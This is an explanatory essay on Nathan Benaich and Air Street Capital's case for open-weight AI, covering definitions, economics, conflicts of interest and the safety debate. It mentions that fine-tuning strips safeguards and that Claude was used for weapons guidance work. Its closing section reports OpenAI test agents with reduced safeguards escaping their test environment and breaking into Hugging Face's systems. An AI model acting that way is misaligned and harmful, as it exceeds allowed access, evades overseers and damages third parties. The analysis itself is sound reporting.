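# Nathan Benaich and Air Street on open-source and open-weight AI

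## Who Benaich and Air Street are, and what "open" means

Nathan Benaich is a venture capitalist who invests in artificial intelligence (AI) companies and edits the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field. Since early 2024, he and his firm, Air Street Capital, have publicly argued for AI models that anyone can download. They say such models speed up research, help small companies compete with large ones and make AI safer, and that the law should not regulate their release. Critics answer that some models are too dangerous to release this way, because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

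That file contains the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through its own service, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and modify them. It may still keep the training data and code secret.

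### The firm and its publications

Benaich came to AI from biology. He has a PhD in cancer research from Cambridge and has invested in AI companies since 2013, he writes in *State of AI Report 2026* (2026). He is the only general partner of Air Street Capital, which invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time, mostly in very young companies, and has backed more than 60 of them. By April 2026 the firm had raised its $232 million third fund.

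The firm publishes its essays on Air Street Press, alongside news about the companies it has invested in. The essays take sides, and the firm does not hide this. In the podcast *Air Street Press*, Benaich lists "campaigning for policy change" among the firm's activities.

The *State of AI Report* has come out every year since 2018, now in October, as a long slide deck on research, industry, politics and safety. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which are graded in the following one. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the British government's AI safety institute, co-wrote it until 2022. On the report's reference page, Benaich counts 31 of the 59 predictions made through 2024 as correct, with geopolitics and investment the weakest subjects at 38% each. The page lists him as sole author since 2023, though the 2024 edition also credits Alex Chalmers, a colleague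 who had advised large technology companies on policy.

The two outlets don't strictly separate surveying the field from arguing a position. In the essay that launched the 2026 edition of the report, for instance, Benaich repeats his own argument about Europe's dependence on foreign AI between figures on chip spending. Readers therefore can't assume that a claim in the report is a survey finding rather than part of his argument.

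### What a start-up gets when it downloads a model

If a start-up that builds software for reading medical insurance claims uses a closed model, it sends each claim to the developer's servers, pays by the amount of text and gets an answer back. It needs no hardware of its own and can use the most capable models on sale. But the developer can change the model or the terms of use whenever it likes. In *The case for open source AI*, Air Street Press' founding essay on the subject, the firm reported that parts of some start-ups' products had broken after unannounced updates, and that start-ups it knew had suffered slowdowns or outages when OpenAI ran short of chips.

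With an open-weight model, the start-up copies the weights onto machines it owns or rents. The claims never leave those machines. The model stays the same until the start-up changes it, and nobody can switch it off from outside. If the company that rents out the machines raises its prices, the start-up can move the same model to another provider.

The start-up can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change what it does. It might train the model on several thousand old claims labeled with the correct decisions, which would adjust the weights to bring the model's decisions closer to those. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they keep the resulting weights and can refuse the job. Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it without the developer's approval, including to stop it from declining harmful requests.

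Downloading also has drawbacks. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls weights by themselves "inert", since someone has to supply the computing power, the surrounding software and the engineers. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of the 1,411 developers surveyed named the cost of infrastructure or computing as an obstacle to using open models, and 24% named maintenance. The start-up usually gives up some capability as well. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* cites a June 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. And with most releases the start-up still can't find out which texts were used in training, so it has no good way to check whether they included the cases used to test the model.

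### Open weights and open source

That last gap separates open-weight models from open-source AI in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. To provide these freedoms, the developer must release the code as well as the weights, along with enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

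Most models that people call open don't meet the definition because they disclose too little about their training data. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the account of its data that the definition requires. Licenses are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. Meta's license for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which breaks the first freedom. But Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all use Apache 2.0, a standard software license that permits almost any use, and AI Central found that only Llama still had custom terms among the models it compared. Companies can therefore use, change and share many strong models without knowing what data they were trained on.

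Developers have reasons to withhold the data recipe. It is the part a competitor would most like to copy, and publishing a list of sources invites copyright suits. But Mozilla mentions a complete release by a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

Air Street often writes "open source" where "open-weight" would be accurate. In the 2024 essay, it makes a single case for openness using evidence from published research papers, software libraries such as PyTorch, and downloadable models. It argues that open work is safer because researchers can "scrutinize every line of code". That is true of a software library, but a file of weights has no lines of code to read. Researchers have to run experiments on the weights to learn what they do, though they can run far more of them than on a closed model.

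Air Street has acknowledged the problem. *State of AI Report 2024*, by Benaich and Chalmers, includes a slide on researchers' complaint that the term is misleading. Air Street Capital's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* calls "open-weight" the precise term for models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

### Distillation and marginal risk

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In the simplest version, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a smaller one on the answers. In a closer version, the smaller model learns to match the probability that the larger one gives to every possible next word. This requires fuller access to the larger model, which anyone with its weights has. Benaich and Chalmers note that Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Distillation makes the distinction between open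 and closed less clear, because a company that can only query a closed model can still transfer some of its ability to a model whose weights it then releases.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of every thousand would-be attackers succeed using search engines and existing models, and that twelve would succeed once a new model's weights were online. The marginal risk of the release is two extra successful attacks per thousand would-be attackers. A second model of equal strength, released a month later, might then add none. The choice of baseline matters so much in arguments about open weights because each release in a series can look harmless compared with the one before, while the total number of successful attacks climbs.

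### What Air Street stands to gain

Air Street makes money when the companies it partly owns become more valuable. Many of them build products on AI models, and a good free model lowers their costs and means they don't have to depend on a single supplier. A law that restricted open weights could therefore cost the firm money.

Air Street's holdings don't all have the same interest in openness, however. Its clearest stake in openness is Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models. Air Street joined a $300 million investment round in the company in 2025, and Air Street Press' *2025 Year in Review* reports more than 400 million downloads of the company's "open-source" FLUX models. The company publishes some weights and sells the rest. FLUX.1 dev, for example, is an open-weight model distilled from the closed FLUX.1 Pro, but its license excludes commercial use, so it too falls short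 of the first freedom. Benaich and Chalmers featured it in the 2024 report, before Air Street invested.

Profluent, which uses AI to design proteins, is harder to classify. It has released OpenCRISPR-1 for others to use, but that is a gene editor its models designed, not a model. Profluent trains its models on a private collection of natural proteins, which Air Street advertises as the largest of its kind.

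Other holdings sell closed products. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, was approaching $200 million in annual revenue in 2025, and Synthesia sells AI-generated video to large companies. A free voice model of equal quality would hurt ElevenLabs. Benaich has also invested in Crusoe and Lambda, which rent out computing power and can profit from open or closed models; Crusoe's data centers serve OpenAI. The portfolio probably gains from open weights overall, since many more of its companies use AI models than sell them, but nobody outside the firm can calculate by how much. Air Street Capital's portfolio page has listed six investments only as "unannounced".

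Benaich also chairs the RAAIS Foundation, a British charity funded by ticket sales from the firm's conference and meetups. In *RAAIS Fellowships*, Air Street Press offered grants of $10,000 to $25,000 for open-source, non-commercial AI research, plus $5,000 of computing time from Lambda, and invited people whose work had commercial potential to get in touch separately. The sums are small, and Open Charities' *The Raais Foundation* gives the charity's spending in the year to March 2025 as £39,935. The grants are better evidence that Benaich believes in open-source AI than that he has a financial motive for supporting it.

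At the end of the 2024 report, Benaich and Chalmers declared "a number of conflicts of interest" as investors in or advisers to companies whose work they cited, and pointed readers to the firm's portfolio page for the names. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition by the education company DeepLearning.AI, still called the conflicts "unspecified". In the 2026 launch essay, Benaich named Black Forest Labs, Profluent and three other companies as his investments when he discussed their fields. The firm calls the report independent, by which it means that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, but Benaich can still own shares in companies that the report covers.

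None of this makes the case for open weights wrong. If a silent update broke a start-up's product, that is true whoever reports it. But an interest tends to affect which facts an author collects and leaves out. This matters most where readers have to take the author's word. For example, Air Street gave neither the names nor the number of the start-ups with broken products, so readers can't tell whether they are typical. It matters much less where Air Street cites a published study that anyone can look up.

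Companies that sell closed models also have a financial motive, since they would face fewer free competitors if governments restricted open ones. Air Street emphasizes this, and predicted in the 2024 essay that "rent-seeking" would turn out to be the real reason for restrictions presented as safety measures. But that motive doesn't refute the companies' arguments, just as Air Street's own motive doesn't refute its arguments.

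### Main statements, 2024 to 2026

The months given for the 2024 essays follow the order of posts in Air Street Press' *Sitemap* for that year.

- **February 2024:** Air Street Press argued in *The case for open source AI* that open AI is vital for research, innovation, competition and safety.
- **June 2024:** Air Street Press called a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models "an avoidable disaster".
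- **August 2024:** Benaich, in *The cathedral and the bazaar*, qualified the firm's enthusiasm with the line "Openness is not a strategy".
- **October 10, 2024:** Benaich and Chalmers reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to catch up with the best closed ones.
- **June 9, 2025:** Benaich, in *'Sovereign AI' is political branding* (2025), criticized national AI projects that run entirely on American technology.
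- **October 9, 2025:** Air Street Press, in *The State of AI 2025* (2025), placed China's DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models within a few points of OpenAI's on reasoning and coding.
- **June 2026:** Air Street Press, in *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, urged Europe to build credible models of its own and warned against relying on Chinese open weights.
- **By July 2026:** Air Street Capital described open-weight releases as instruments of industrial policy in *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*.
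- **October 8, 2026:** Benaich reported in the ninth *State of AI Report* that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had turned to a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

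## Air Street's case: research, start-ups and competition

*The case for open source AI*, published by Air Street Press in February 2024, opens by imagining a present in which AT&T and AOL control the internet, pages load slowly, and Amazon is just an online bookshop. Air Street uses the scene to argue that nothing guaranteed the open web. In the 1990s, the telecoms industry lobbied for proprietary alternatives, and Microsoft pushed its own expensive web server. Microsoft lost to LAMP, a set of free programs that includes Linux and Apache, which the essay describes as more flexible and easier to scale. Air Street sees AI as a continuation of this conflict between people who share technology and companies that act as its gatekeepers.

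The history is accurate but selective. Microsoft lost the web server market to Apache but kept the desktop, where Windows stayed proprietary and free rivals never came close to its market share. The analogy only helps Air Street if AI models are more like web servers than desktop operating systems.

### Shared work and research

The essay credits openness with most of the past decade's progress in AI. The paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an early method of generating realistic images, gave enough detail for other researchers to build many variants. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two free software libraries, spared researchers from writing low-level code. In 2018 Google released the language model BERT with its paper, code and weights, and Hugging Face's Transformers library made such models easy to load and use. OpenAI also released the weights of GPT-2, though co-founder Ilya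 Sutskever later told The Verge that openness had been a mistake.

Most of these examples are papers and libraries, which closed developers also use and contribute to. Developers could all keep their weights private and still share PyTorch. BERT and GPT-2 are better evidence for open weights, but they are old.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by counting the models that appear in research papers. Among papers that used several model families, open-weight models made up 59.3% of all uses, but such papers often compare many models, so a model's presence doesn't mean the researchers relied on it. Papers that used a single family are a better guide. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22.0% of those and made up about half of the open-weight choices, which implies that roughly 44% of single-family papers used an open-weight model. Researchers clearly want downloadable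 models, but the paper cautions against calling this a movement toward open science, since a few Chinese model families account for most of the open-weight use.

Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, co-founded Together AI, a platform for building open models. In an autumn 2024 interview with Air Street Press, he explained why weights alone aren't enough for science. Researchers also need the training data to check whether a model saw the test questions in training. GPT-4, for example, solved every problem from before 2021 on the programming contest site Codeforces and none of the newer ones. GPT-4 is a closed model, but researchers have the same problem with an open-weight model whose training data is secret. A study Liang co-wrote found that only nine of 30 major language models came with enough information to check whether they had seen the test questions.

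Fine-tuning is also riskier without the original training data. A model can lose old abilities while it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing some of the original data back in can help, but someone with only the weights has to guess what to add.

Liang named several projects that do publish code, weights, most intermediate versions and at least some data, including OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and EleutherAI's Pythia. Other researchers can in principle reproduce these models, but such models make up a shrinking share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which analyzed Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, found that models with only open weights overtook truly open-source ones for the first time in 2025.

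### What carries over from the Harvard estimate

Air Street cites a Harvard Business School analysis to show what openness is worth to companies. The analysis found that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source didn't exist. The Open Source Initiative's *Practical Open Source 2024* reports two other results from that research. Widely used open-source software has a "supply-side" value of $4.15 billion, roughly what it would cost to rewrite the code once. Its "demand-side" value, roughly what users would pay if each had to replace the code separately, is $8.8 trillion. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because so many firms use the same code.

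Some of this logic applies to weights, since a thousand companies can copy the result of one training run for almost nothing. But without a free library, a company has to write or buy one, whereas without an open model it can rent a closed one by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Choosing an open model therefore saves the difference in price between the two models, minus the cost of the extra work of using the open one. A large model also needs expensive chips every time it runs, unlike most libraries.

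The bigger difference is in how software and language models are produced. A volunteer can fix a bug in a software library in an evening. Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy*, from July 2024, put the cost of Llama 3 at more than $100 million and pointed out that a language model needs centralized development, while an operating system can grow from many small contributions. Users can take over a library if its maintainers quit, but if Meta stops releasing Llama models, they can only keep and fine-tune the old weights, because they lack the data and money to train the next version.

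Nobody seems to have produced an equivalent of the 3.5 figure for open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of their economic effects and relied instead on parallel trends, such as GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the previous year's. The count shows a lot of activity but doesn't measure how much money anyone saved.

### Control for start-ups

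The essay's practical argument is that start-ups need control over the models they build on, because closed providers change their models without warning and sometimes go down. Downloading the weights prevents unannounced changes, but it protects against outages only if a company can keep its own machines running. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026), which opposes restrictions on open models, concedes that most users don't want to do that. These users rent open models from hosting companies, which can also have outages, though users can switch hosts.

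In Mozilla's developer survey, more developers used open models than closed ones (79% against 71%, with half using both), but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than those still using them to complain of operational problems, and about equally likely to complain of cost. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

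The case for customization looks stronger than it did in 2024. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes two examples from that summer. Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model to review documents, a job it had previously given to Anthropic's Claude. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 further and announced that the result beat the leading American closed models on complex legal tasks. Harvey had previously customized closed models, so it had experience with both approaches. Both examples involve specialized work, where a company's own data and expertise can make up for a weaker starting model.

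### Prices and gatekeepers

On competition, Air Street argues that few start-ups could afford to train a strong model, so if a handful of large companies had the only ones and kept them closed, they could charge what they liked. In the essay, it predicts that these companies would cite safety but act for profit. This concern was current in early 2024, when Mistral, a French start-up that had begun as an open lab, had just kept its latest model closed. Chatham House, a London policy institute, noted that critics questioned how far safety explained such decisions. The Fortune piece made much the same argument in August 2026 about proposals to ban open weights in the United States.

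The claim about motive is hard to test, but there is plenty of evidence on prices. According to *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model, o1. By Mozilla's count, the lowest price for a GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Open weights contributed to that fall, but so did better chips and competition among closed developers, and these figures don't separate the causes. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, but other hosts can try to undercut it because the weights are public.

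According to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, open models account for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. Suppose both shares describe the same market, where customers buy 100 tokens for 100 cents. The 20 open tokens bring in 4 cents, or 0.2 cents each, and the 80 closed tokens bring in 96 cents, or 1.2 cents each. Customers therefore pay, on average, one-sixth as much for an open token as for a closed one.

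The figures appear to come from Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. If so, the assumption holds. MIT Sloan reports that from May to September 2025 closed models had close to 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and nearly 96% of its revenue. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86, which is about eight times as much rather than six, though the rounded shares could account for the difference. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running models, and Nagle noted that it attracts people unusually willing to try open ones.

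Usage has changed a great deal since then. In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers traffic through one company's service, open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens in June 2026, up from 11% in April, but under 4% of spending. By the same calculation, an open token brought in at most about a tenth of the revenue of a closed one. Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, as Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* notes. On OpenRouter, open models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified in a 2026 snapshot by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, so the 20% figure is badly out of date there.

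For buyers, these ratios overstate the discount on any particular job. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter that is unrelated to Benaich's report, found that users tend to choose closed models for valuable tasks and open models for cheap, high-volume ones, so the averages compare different kinds of work. The best open model costs about 60% as much as the best closed one, according to Mozilla's figures from September 2026. Someone sorting a million customer emails with a small open model might save far more.

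The OpenRouter study also found that a model priced 10% lower was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. That result compares different models, and cheap ones are often weaker, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer cut the price of one model. But it suggests that many customers care more about quality and reliability than about price.

### Who pays for the next model

Low prices help Air Street's start-ups but make it harder for developers to recover the cost of training the models those start-ups download. Excluding running costs, a developer that spent $100 million on training would have to sell about 54 trillion tokens to recover it at the average closed price of $1.86 per million tokens, or about 435 trillion at the open price of $0.23.

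Even that is optimistic, because other companies can host an open model and keep the revenue. Nolan reports that, in early talks, Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from services based on Kimi K3. A developer that received 30% of the revenue, at the same average price, would need customers to buy about 1,450 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek, for example, took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026 and made a net loss of roughly $106 million, according to its accounts. Its business of selling access to models had a gross margin of 82.9%, but that profit didn't cover the company's other costs. DeepSeek was seeking another $7.4 billion from investors, who would in effect subsidize everyone using its weights.

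The 2024 essay cites Databricks as proof that openness can pay. Its founders created Spark, a free program for processing large amounts of data, and built a successful company by selling proprietary features and services around it. That worked partly because Spark was cheap to develop compared with a frontier model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that this compromise between community and commerce is breaking down for the largest models because they cost so much to train. Developers have responded in different ways. Newcomer reported in June 2026 that Meta had pulled back from its open strategy, while Poolside, a model developer valued at $12 billion, had reorganized around open source. Air Street has a stake in the outcome because Poolside is in its portfolio, according to Air Street Press's March 2026 announcement of the firm's third fund.

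The shift looks smaller in data on American business spending than in the token counts. Ramp, a company that tracks its business customers' spending, found that 6.1% of those buying AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. In July, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, and both shares were still rising. These are shares of businesses, not of tokens, and they miss companies that run open models on their own machines. Still, Nolan cites Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, as finding that the shift has not yet reduced spending on Anthropic and OpenAI.

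Kharazian also found a limit to what those leaders can charge. Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from the company. Most customers chose a cheaper model, often another closed one. The gatekeepers Air Street describes can't charge whatever they like in a market like this, although they might be able to if their open and closed rivals disappeared.

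### "Openness is not a strategy"

Benaich saw the funding problem early. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, which Benaich considered the first open model to match the best closed ones. *The cathedral and the bazaar* asks whether the release was a turning point for AI research and business. Benaich released the audio version on August 8, 2024. The line "Openness is not a strategy" comes from the description of that version, not from the essay.

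The title comes from a 1997 essay by the programmer Eric Raymond. In Raymond's cathedral, a small group builds software in isolation and releases it when it is ready. In the bazaar, which produced Linux, developers release early and often, and thousands of users find and fix the bugs. Benaich argues that open models are built like cathedrals: "Meta has recreated the cathedral, it's just made access free." Outsiders can fine-tune Llama, but they have no say in how Meta trains it or when it releases the next version.

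Publishing the training data wouldn't change this. Benaich asks readers to imagine that compiling code, the nearly free step that turns a programmer's text into a working program, cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Everyone could read and edit the code, but hardly anyone could afford to run the edited version. Even BLOOM, which several teams built together through Hugging Face, only enlarged the group of core contributors. Cost is a more serious objection to the Linux analogy than Liang's point about missing data, which a developer can fix by publishing the data.

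Benaich contrasts Llama with React, a free library for building web pages that also came from Meta. Meta let outsiders contribute to React, brought some of them into its core team and, after complaints in 2017, adopted a more permissive license. Companies came to trust React because no single firm could change it at will. Llama's users have neither that assurance nor a contract, whereas a closed provider can at least sign a long-term agreement. This argument nearly reverses the February essay, which described the closed providers as the unstable ones. A company that has downloaded Llama 3.1 can keep using it unchanged, so Benaich's worry is about future versions, and Meta's later retreat showed that the worry was reasonable.

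Benaich also argued in the essay that developers were wasting hundreds of millions of dollars on nearly identical models, when the original idea of open source was to share the costs of one project. One analysis of Hugging Face found that 1% of models received 99% of downloads and that 70% had never been downloaded.

But Benaich still made the earlier case for open weights. He argued that they help academics, who can examine and modify them, and start-ups, which can test an idea cheaply and replace the model later. He also argued that at least one good open model is needed to keep closed providers "honest" on price. The essay suggested that if computing became cheap enough, a non-profit such as Mozilla or Apache could train a large open model once or twice a year for others to distill into smaller ones.

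For many applications, though, Benaich predicted that AI would look more like Windows than Linux. That prediction has held up well when measured by spending but not by tokens, at least on OpenRouter. Benaich also expected very few technology companies to use a model like Llama for more than early trials, and dismissed much fine-tuning as "the right to repaint the cathedral door". Harvey and Thomson Reuters have since built products by fine-tuning such models.

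## Does releasing weights make AI safer or more dangerous?

Fine-tuning, which let Harvey adapt Kimi K3 to legal work, also lets people remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals come from the same weights as everything else the model does. *Beyond the Binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes removing safeguards as cheap and easy. It also cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken them while fine-tuning a model for something else, and that standard tests often miss the change.

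### The case for restriction

When a closed model's safeguards fail, its developer can block the method used to get around them, close the accounts of people who misused the model, or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this for copies that other people run.

A closed developer can also see how people use its model. In the 2026 report, Benaich describes a group in northern Yemen that used several instances of Anthropic's Claude to develop guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Claude's safeguards didn't prevent the work, but Anthropic discovered and reported it. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no AI company would have had a record. Companies that host open models can keep records too, but anyone who wants to avoid being recorded can run the model privately.

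Licenses don't solve the problem of misuse. Meta's license prohibited military use of its models, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used them for military purposes.

The Centre proposes that developers test each advanced model against specific threats, such as help with a cyberattack, before release. Developers would still post the weights of models below an agreed risk threshold online. If a model above the threshold is scientifically useful, vetted researchers could download it, much as they get medical data from the UK Biobank, or experiment on it in a controlled environment without copying the weights. The Centre accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these options, but it doesn't ask developers to withdraw existing ones. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had also argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers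 should hold back the weights of some very capable models, at least at first.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, set out its position in a July 2026 post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and says the company has never advocated a ban. Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could do without releasing them. His second worry, which involves open weights, is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help with either, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

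Anthropic instead wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic doesn't specify in the post what should happen when a model fails. If failure blocked release, the tests would amount to a ban on publishing that model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than a small open-source team. The firm considers Anthropic's proposed exemption for less capable models the right answer, but doesn't think AI laboratories should set the threshold alone.

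Testing can also miss capabilities. MIRI (2024), a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, told the US government that no existing method could reliably rule out a capability, even after training. Users can also get more out of a model after its release. In a study that Benaich cites, better tools and context raised the success rate of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 programming tasks, with no change to the weights. The developer of a closed model can restrict access after discovering such a jump, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to release it based on earlier tests.

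### Did safety groups try to ban existing models?

Air Street Press was harsher in its 2024 essay, accusing well-funded safety organizations of lobbying for rules that would "ban existing open source models". It didn't name the organizations, but it may have been referring to a list that the pseudonymous critic 1a3orn compiled a month earlier and Ben's Bites (2024) carried.

The list begins with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. By 1a3orn's account, it proposed strict rules for any model that used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, had more than about 80 billion parameters (individual weights), or scored above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The limit on training would have covered Meta's Llama 2, released soon afterwards, in July 2023. Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens, and then by six, gives a common estimate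 of the operations used in training. For the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the estimate is 8.4 × 10²³, more than eight times the limit. 1a3orn argues that developers couldn't have met the rules while publishing their weights.

The Center for AI Policy, a separate lobbying group, wanted a federal authority to license advanced models. In the discussion under its launch post, Center for AI Policy (2023) explained that it had set its own threshold on the MMLU benchmark, also 70%, just above Llama 2's score of 68.9%, because it saw no point in regulating models weaker than one people could already use. Commenters replied that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%, and pointed out that Llama 2 itself met another of the group's criteria, training on more than a trillion tokens. The group conceded that probably no existing model could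 cause a catastrophe and said it might raise the threshold. According to 1a3orn, it later did, but the new threshold would still have covered Falcon 180B, a public model from the United Arab Emirates.

A third proposal, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), recommended that the European Union's AI Act impose stricter requirements on more capable models. 1a3orn reads it as requiring developers to be able to retract deployed models, which nobody can do with published weights.

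Air Street's charge is therefore largely right about how some 2023 proposals would have affected models that were public by early 2024. But "ban" is a loose word for licensing rules, and the Center for AI Policy at least tried to exempt Llama 2. Neither American proposal became law. The charge doesn't apply to *Beyond the Binary* or to Anthropic's position in 2026.

### Testing Air Street's reply

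Air Street first answers the case for restriction by arguing that "the burden of proof falls on" anyone who wants to fundamentally change how people develop and use technology. It said nobody had yet shown that a compressed version of public knowledge was uniquely dangerous.

A government can repeal a bad restriction, but nobody can undo a bad release, so it is reasonable to ask for some evidence of safety before developers publish the most capable models. This doesn't justify demanding proof, because no developer could supply it if MIRI is right that tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities. Neither side can prove its case beyond doubt, so requiring one of them to do so would mostly decide the argument in advance.

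The essay's main evidence is a January 2024 study from RAND, an American research organization. Air Street reports that language models were no better than search engines at helping to plan a biological attack. In the study, teams planned a fictional attack, some with internet access alone and others with a language model as well. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

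This study tested marginal risk directly, and Air Street was right to take it seriously. But it involved few teams, so it could have missed a modest effect. It measured the quality of plans rather than anyone's ability to carry them out, and used models from 2023. RAND also cautioned that the study hadn't measured how far those models were from being useful to an attacker.

Later assessments are less reassuring. *Beyond the Binary* describes a newer RAND report warning that general-purpose models were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. The US National Academies, which mainly examined specialized biological design tools, were less alarmed. Both agreed that an attacker would still need substantial expertise, which supports Air Street's remark that a book of instructions doesn't conjure up a laboratory. But the early RAND result described the models of its time, so it can't show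 that later ones are safe to release.

The claim that models only repeat public knowledge has held up less well in computer security. In 2024 Air Street wrote that better open models "do nothing" to distribute dangerous information or act on it. Models now work as agents that run programs and pursue a task over many steps, so in this field they can act on such information themselves, without a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had found a weakness in their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

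#### Closed models fail too

Air Street is right that users regularly trick closed models into answering forbidden requests, and *Beyond the Binary* concedes that even heavily protected models remain vulnerable. The fair comparison for an open release is therefore a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail, which makes the marginal risk of the release lower, but not zero. The developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard for every user at once, and an attacker has to keep finding new tricks while risking detection, whereas someone who downloads an open model only has to remove its safeguards once.

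Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One method trains a model to resist later tampering. Another, called unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. *Beyond the Binary* describes both as promising but immature, partly because users may be able to restore the erased knowledge. Anthropic also points to research on modular training that might make open models safer.

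#### Reading a model and reading code

Weights have no lines of code to scrutinize, and they are also harder to repair than software. A programmer who finds a bug can usually correct the faulty lines, but a researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous answers may not know which of its billions of numbers to change. Even after a corrected release, the old copies remain in circulation.

Protect AI's Guardian, a security tool that scans model files on Hugging Face for backdoors and similar flaws, has helped identify vulnerabilities in thousands of open models. But users can't tell from a clean scan how a model will behave.

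Publishing the training data and code would allow closer scrutiny, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for truly open-source models for science and society. The Centre for Future Generations warns that publishing them could also make misuse easier by helping people retrain a model for harmful purposes.

#### Safety research on open models

The argument that open weights help safety research is stronger. Air Street relies on a blog post by Beren Millidge, formerly of the AI safety company Conjecture, who credits open models with advances in sparse coding. This technique breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns that researchers can try to interpret. Researchers need to record that activity as the model runs, which ordinary customers of a closed service can't do, so outsiders need either downloadable weights or special access from the developer.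 Developers' own staff can do this work on closed models, and Millidge also mentions Anthropic's contributions to sparse coding.

One blog post can't show how much safety research depends on open weights, and the essay gives no count. The nearest available figure, that roughly 44% of single-family papers used an open-weight model, covers AI research in general. It also doesn't show that researchers need the most capable open models, since many experiments work on small ones that no serious proposal would now restrict. The Centre's controlled environments could support some of the other experiments, if developers paid for them and didn't deny their critics access.

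### Attackers, defenders and Hugging Face

OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards for the test. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, accessed credentials and downloaded four private repositories. About 700 agents joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, according to Mishcon de Reya, while Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself.

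Hugging Face asked commercial AI services to help analyze the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing attack commands and malicious code. This left the defenders with less access to capable tools than the attacking agents, whose operator had relaxed the restrictions. The company turned instead to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

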